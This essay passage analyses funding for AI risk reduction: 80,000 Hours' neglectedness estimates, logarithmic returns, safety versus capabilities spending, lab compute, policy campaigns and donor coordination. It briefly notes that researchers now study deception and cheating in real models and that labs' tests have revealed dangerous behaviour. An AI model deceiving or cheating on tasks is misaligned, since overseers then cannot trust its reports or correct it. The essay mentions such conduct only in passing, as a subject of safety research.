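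80,000 Hours estimates that AI risk receives less than 1% as much investment as global health. If the two problems were equally large and solvable, and returns diminished as the next part describes, extra work on AI risk would do about 100 times as much good as extra work on global health. 80,000 Hours then raises the figure because an AI catastrophe could be so much larger, and lowers it because progress on AI risk is harder and because very large differences between causes tend to shrink on closer inspection. Its final figure is again about 100, which it calls an attempt to balance these considerations.

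This calculation compares AI risk with global health, another problem that the same person could work on, and leaves out capabilities spending. 80,000 Hours calls the 1,000 people "tiny" beside the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest in more powerful AI, but its estimate would be the same if the companies invested half as much.

The 1% is also going out of date. 80,000 Hours estimates that government and grant funding for alignment and control is at most about $1 billion. If $1 billion implies a hundredfold advantage over global health, the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from private funders in 2026 implies a 54-fold advantage. Counting the labs' own safety spending would reduce the advantage further.

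80,000 Hours offers a second estimate that doesn't depend on neglectedness. It suggests that 10,000 determined people could plausibly lower the risk by 1%, saving 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 each. That is perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save over a career by earning money and giving it to global health.

This depends on what "1%" means. Eighty million lives is 1% of everyone alive, so to save that many, the 10,000 people would have to lower the risk by a full percentage point, which is a fifth of the total if the risk is 5%. If they removed only a hundredth of a 5% risk, they would save 4 million lives, or 400 per person, which is no better than giving to global health. So the case for AI safety over global health depends on the risk being high or the field being fairly effective, and neglectedness alone doesn't establish either.

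### Logarithmic returns

The usual assumption about how returns diminish comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*. A research field contains many unrelated problems, and some cost thousands of times as much to solve as others. People tend to solve the cheapest and most useful ones first. If the problems are spread fairly evenly across orders of magnitude of cost, a field gains about as much by growing from $1 million to $10 million as by growing from $10 million to $100 million. In symbols:

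benefit = k × ln S + a constant

S is spending on safety, and k measures how much good a given percentage increase does. The marginal value of a dollar is the slope of this curve:

marginal value = k ÷ S

Each doubling of the field's budget adds the same benefit but costs twice as much as the one before, so each dollar adds half as much on average.

The evidence for the formula comes from other fields. The total number of drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while research spending has grown exponentially, as the formula predicts. Cotton-Barratt admits that the drug figures may have other causes. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher found the same pattern in first-rate scientific discoveries. Manufacturing costs also tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles, though the formula explains this only with extra assumptions about how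 firms learn.

Cotton-Barratt calls the law a first approximation that should fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. One study of scientists found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young fields.

How quickly returns diminish matters because AI safety is a young field whose spending has grown from about $9 million in 2017 to an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, a factor of 206. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, the marginal value of a dollar has fallen by the same factor. If benefits grow with the square root of spending, it has fallen only about 14-fold. Both estimates of the fall are illustrations, and the spending totals are not directly comparable because the 2017 figure is a forecast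 of spending and the 2026 figure includes grants that cover several years.

Much else has changed since then. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real models, which should make each project more informative. AI agents do some of the research, and experienced people can supervise newcomers. If powerful AI is closer than it seemed then, work that bears on it is more urgent. These changes raise k, but higher salaries and larger computing bills lower it because each dollar buys less.

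Under logarithmic returns, k would have to be about 200 times higher in 2026 than in 2017 for a dollar to do as much good. Few people would defend an increase that large, so the next dollar probably does less good than a dollar did in 2017. It could still do much more good than a dollar spent on most other problems.

### The average and the next unit

A field's record is a poor guide to what an extra person or dollar would achieve. Suppose the number of people working on AI safety grew from 1,000 to 10,000 under logarithmic returns. The first newcomer would do about four times as much good as the average newcomer, and the last would do about 40% as much. So if 10,000 people are estimated to save an average of 8,000 lives each, someone deciding whether to join now could still save far more or far fewer.

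Cotton-Barratt points out that if nobody does a piece of research today, somebody will often do it later. The average value of the research would be the right measure only if today were the last chance to do it. If another funder would have supported a project next year, a grant now makes the project happen one year earlier.

The essay's medical example shows how to quantify this. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in resources corresponds to a gain of about 0.6 months. With that figure and a forecast of future spending, an analyst can estimate how far ahead of schedule an extra grant puts the field. AI safety has no measure like life expectancy, so the same calculation can't be done there. A year's head start could be worth very little or almost everything, depending on whether dangerous systems arrive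 before the research would have happened anyway.

### When the gap itself matters

Simple models can illustrate whether the size of capabilities spending, C, should affect where a donor gives, but nobody has fitted them to data.

Suppose first that safety depends on how well safety work keeps up with capabilities:

benefit = k × ln(S ÷ C) = k × ln S − k × ln C

A larger C makes everyone less safe, but an extra dollar for safety changes only the first term, so its marginal value is still k ÷ S. If S is $1.85 billion, another $185 million adds about 0.095 × k, whether capabilities spending is $740 billion (400 times S) or $22.5 billion (about 12 times S). The higher ratio is a good reason to be more worried, but in this model it doesn't make a donation more effective.

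No one has shown that safety spending must reach a fixed fraction of C before it achieves anything, but the result would change if it did. If the threshold were 1% of data-centre investment, the field would need $7.4 billion a year and would have a quarter of that. Another $185 million would achieve nothing by itself, and the target would double if data-centre investment doubled. The ratio of safety spending to C would then be the most important number in the debate, and proposals to reserve a third of research budgets for safety would clearly make sense.

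If people are unsure where the threshold is, C again drops out of the calculation. Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of C, with each tenfold range equally likely. Safety spending at 0.25% of C would then have about a 13% chance of being enough, and raising it by a tenth would add 1.4 percentage points. That gain would be the same for any C, as long as safety spending stayed between 0.1% and 100% of it. Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns from a related argument about a single problem of unknown difficulty.

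Capabilities spending also matters if it makes the danger arrive sooner. Suppose a training programme takes two years to produce researchers, who then work until powerful AI arrives. A grant to the programme buys four years of work from each researcher if powerful AI is six years away, but only one year if it is three years away. Halving the time removes three-quarters of the grant's value, while a grant for experiments next month loses little or nothing. Fast growth in capabilities is therefore a reason to prefer work that produces results soon, but a weaker reason to give more money to risk reduction as a whole.

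### More money

The case for larger budgets rests mainly on how much is at stake. Even with its units corrected, Jones's model implies that spending is too low under most assumptions about how well safety research works.

Some evidence also suggests that good projects are easier to find than they used to be. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz describes three rounds of recommending grants for SFF. Worthy applications were hard to find in the first, in 2021 or earlier, but abundant in 2024. By 2025, many good applicants were outgrowing SFF's ability to support them. Manifund reports that SFF recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the top of its forecast of $14 million to $28 million. Much of the increase came from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a second donor. The recommenders therefore had no trouble finding places for the extra money, though it is too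 early to know whether those grants were as good as earlier ones.

Diminishing returns, the shortage of grantmakers and the money that may come from AI companies' staff all count against this reading. If new donors added another $1.85 billion a year, the next dollar would be worth half as much under logarithmic returns, which gives existing donors a reason to give before the new money arrives. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave three general reasons for early work: nobody knows when a risk will come, returns diminish, and more people will probably work on the problem later, as has certainly happened with AI.

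A small donor shouldn't simply copy a large one. Mowshowitz warns that the best of the easily recognised opportunities have probably been funded already, so those left tend to be worse. A donor does better with a project that others haven't heard of, run by people whose work the donor knows first-hand.

Rich donors can add independence. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* suggested that $1 billion in a separate foundation could be worth several times as much as $1 billion added to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The advantage is probably smaller now, because Coefficient Giving's share of Manifund's total is falling from 72% to 54%. But a lot of the new money depends on AI companies' shares, so donors with no stake in those companies still add a scarce kind of independence. Coefficient Giving seems to recognise this conflict of interest. It normally donates its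 shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the policies it funds.

### More skilled people and founders

Funders' behaviour supports this reading. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind pays founders to start organisations and offers from $20 million to more than $200 million to expand them. A funder short of money would have little reason to advertise for people to spend it. The estimate that each new grantmaker directs tens of millions of dollars in a year also supports this reading.

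Some topics have hardly anyone working on them. 80,000 Hours counts only tens of people who work directly on preventing someone from using AI to seize lasting power. If the number were 50, then under logarithmic returns an extra person would do about 20 times as much good there as in alignment and control, provided the problem is as important and as solvable. Both conditions are doubtful. People may have avoided the topic because it is hard to see what would help.

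The shortage, though, is of people such as experienced research managers and founders who can hire and lead 20 people. MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so another inexperienced applicant may mostly displace someone nearly as good, while an experienced manager or a capable founder adds much more. AI agents could widen this difference, since they can already do some of the work that new researchers would otherwise learn from.

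For an individual, fit can matter more than any of these averages. 80,000 Hours says that an excellent opportunity on its second tier of problems beats a mediocre one on a top problem, and that a great economist shouldn't retrain as a biologist. The same reasoning applies to an excellent civil servant who would make a mediocre interpretability researcher. Donors can apply it too, by paying for supervisors and managers as well as courses for beginners.

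### More compute for safety inside labs

A lab has more control than anyone else over how much compute its safety researchers get. The reports from OpenAI's superalignment team are the clearest evidence that a lack of chips has held safety work back, and a more recent experiment suggests how much can now be done with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem in 2026. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

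If the researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed more than twice as much of the gap per hour as the agents did. But at $600,000 a year each, both researchers together cost about $23,000 for the week, so the agents achieved roughly five times as much per dollar. This result comes from one task, where the agents could use a score to check whether they were improving. It is good evidence for putting more compute into similar problems, but weak evidence about problems where nobody knows how to measure success.

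More chips would help less with safety research that depends mainly on human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its own work relies mainly on such expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

A reader of *how much of ai labs research is safety* objects more bluntly that nothing the labs' safety teams do could prevent a catastrophe. The reader thinks the world would be slightly safer without those teams, because governments would be easier to persuade to shut the labs down. The reader offers no evidence, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the dangerous behaviour that labs' own tests have revealed.

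A lab that finds these objections unconvincing can act quickly, since doubling a 6% share would take little from its other research. Anthropic says it expects its figures would shift if labs coordinated on slowing down, which suggests that competition helps keep the share where it is. If so, governments could change the share more easily than any single lab could. Outside donors have little influence over how a lab uses its chips, but they can rent compute for independent researchers, who may need it more.

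### Policy and slower development

In the model where benefit depends on S ÷ C, cutting capabilities spending (C) by 1% does as much good as raising risk-reduction spending (S) by 1%. That 1% is $7.4 billion of the $740 billion spent on capabilities, but only $18.5 million of the $1.85 billion spent on risk reduction. An $18.5 million policy campaign would therefore match the same sum in research grants if it had a one-in-ten chance of lowering capabilities spending by 10%.

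Larger cuts would do much more. If all capabilities spending fell as steeply as capabilities research does in Dean and Larsen's example, the benefit in the model would equal that of raising safety spending 3.3-fold, or by about $4.3 billion a year. The model leaves out the benefits people would lose if AI arrived later, so it understates the downside of slowing down. It also assumes the cut applies everywhere.

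The second assumption is more doubtful. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports that Anthropic has warned that a slowdown by only one lab, or a poorly coordinated slowdown, could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it gives the company an excuse not to stop alone, but it is still a good reason not to expect much from one lab's restraint.

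That leaves governments, whose attitude has been mixed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that when Amodei asked for regulation in September 2026, President Trump called the risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could set a safe pace on their own. The White House accord that followed is voluntary, though the midterm results have since made legislation more likely.

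Cotton-Barratt expects logarithmic returns from lobbying too, if it covers a range of separate changes. Spending on many state bills, technical standards and testing rules might have such returns. A single federal law on the pace of AI either passes or fails, so it is closer to the threshold model. Nobody would know in advance whether the campaign's last few million dollars would decide the outcome or be wasted.

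On this reading, governments have the most to do, because only they can bind every lab in a country. Leicht raised the problem that there are too few organisations and their tactics are too similar, so donors who accept this reading would do more by supporting new kinds of groups than by enlarging existing ones. Researchers can help by working on ways to verify how labs use their chips, since labs have little reason to slow down together if they can't check on each other.

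### When many donors reason alike

All of these comparisons estimate the effect of one more dollar or hour, assuming everyone else carries on as before. That assumption is reasonable for a single donor with $50,000, but it can mislead a group of donors who all follow the same advice.

Suppose policy groups receive $20 million a year, and 20 donors with $50 million each decide that this is the most neglected part of the field. Each calculates the value of a gift as k ÷ $20 million. If all of them give, the groups have $1.02 billion, and the last dollar does about a fiftieth of what the donors expected. Each calculation would have been right if only one donor had made it. Something similar could plausibly happen in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees, who know many of the same people, will be able to sell their shares at about the same time. Donors would do better to estimate how much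 a cause will have after the others have given.

The opposite mistake is to hold back because somebody else will probably pay. Mowshowitz objects to donors who insist on being the funder of last resort, giving only when a project would otherwise fail. If every donor follows that rule, a charity gains by spending its reserves on minor projects and then appealing for money to save its main one. A charity that protects its main work and keeps costs low looks as if it doesn't need help, so it gets less. Mowshowitz calls this kind of waiting defection, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because it saves each donor money but leaves all of them with worse charities.

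The problem is worse when a project needs a minimum amount of money. If a new organisation needs $20 million to be worth starting, and no donor will give more than $10 million, each donor can correctly conclude that their gift alone would achieve nothing. Donors can avoid this by making their gifts conditional on each other. For example, Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together, on condition that other funders matched it. Lightcone Commons now expects to give out about $45 million in that round.
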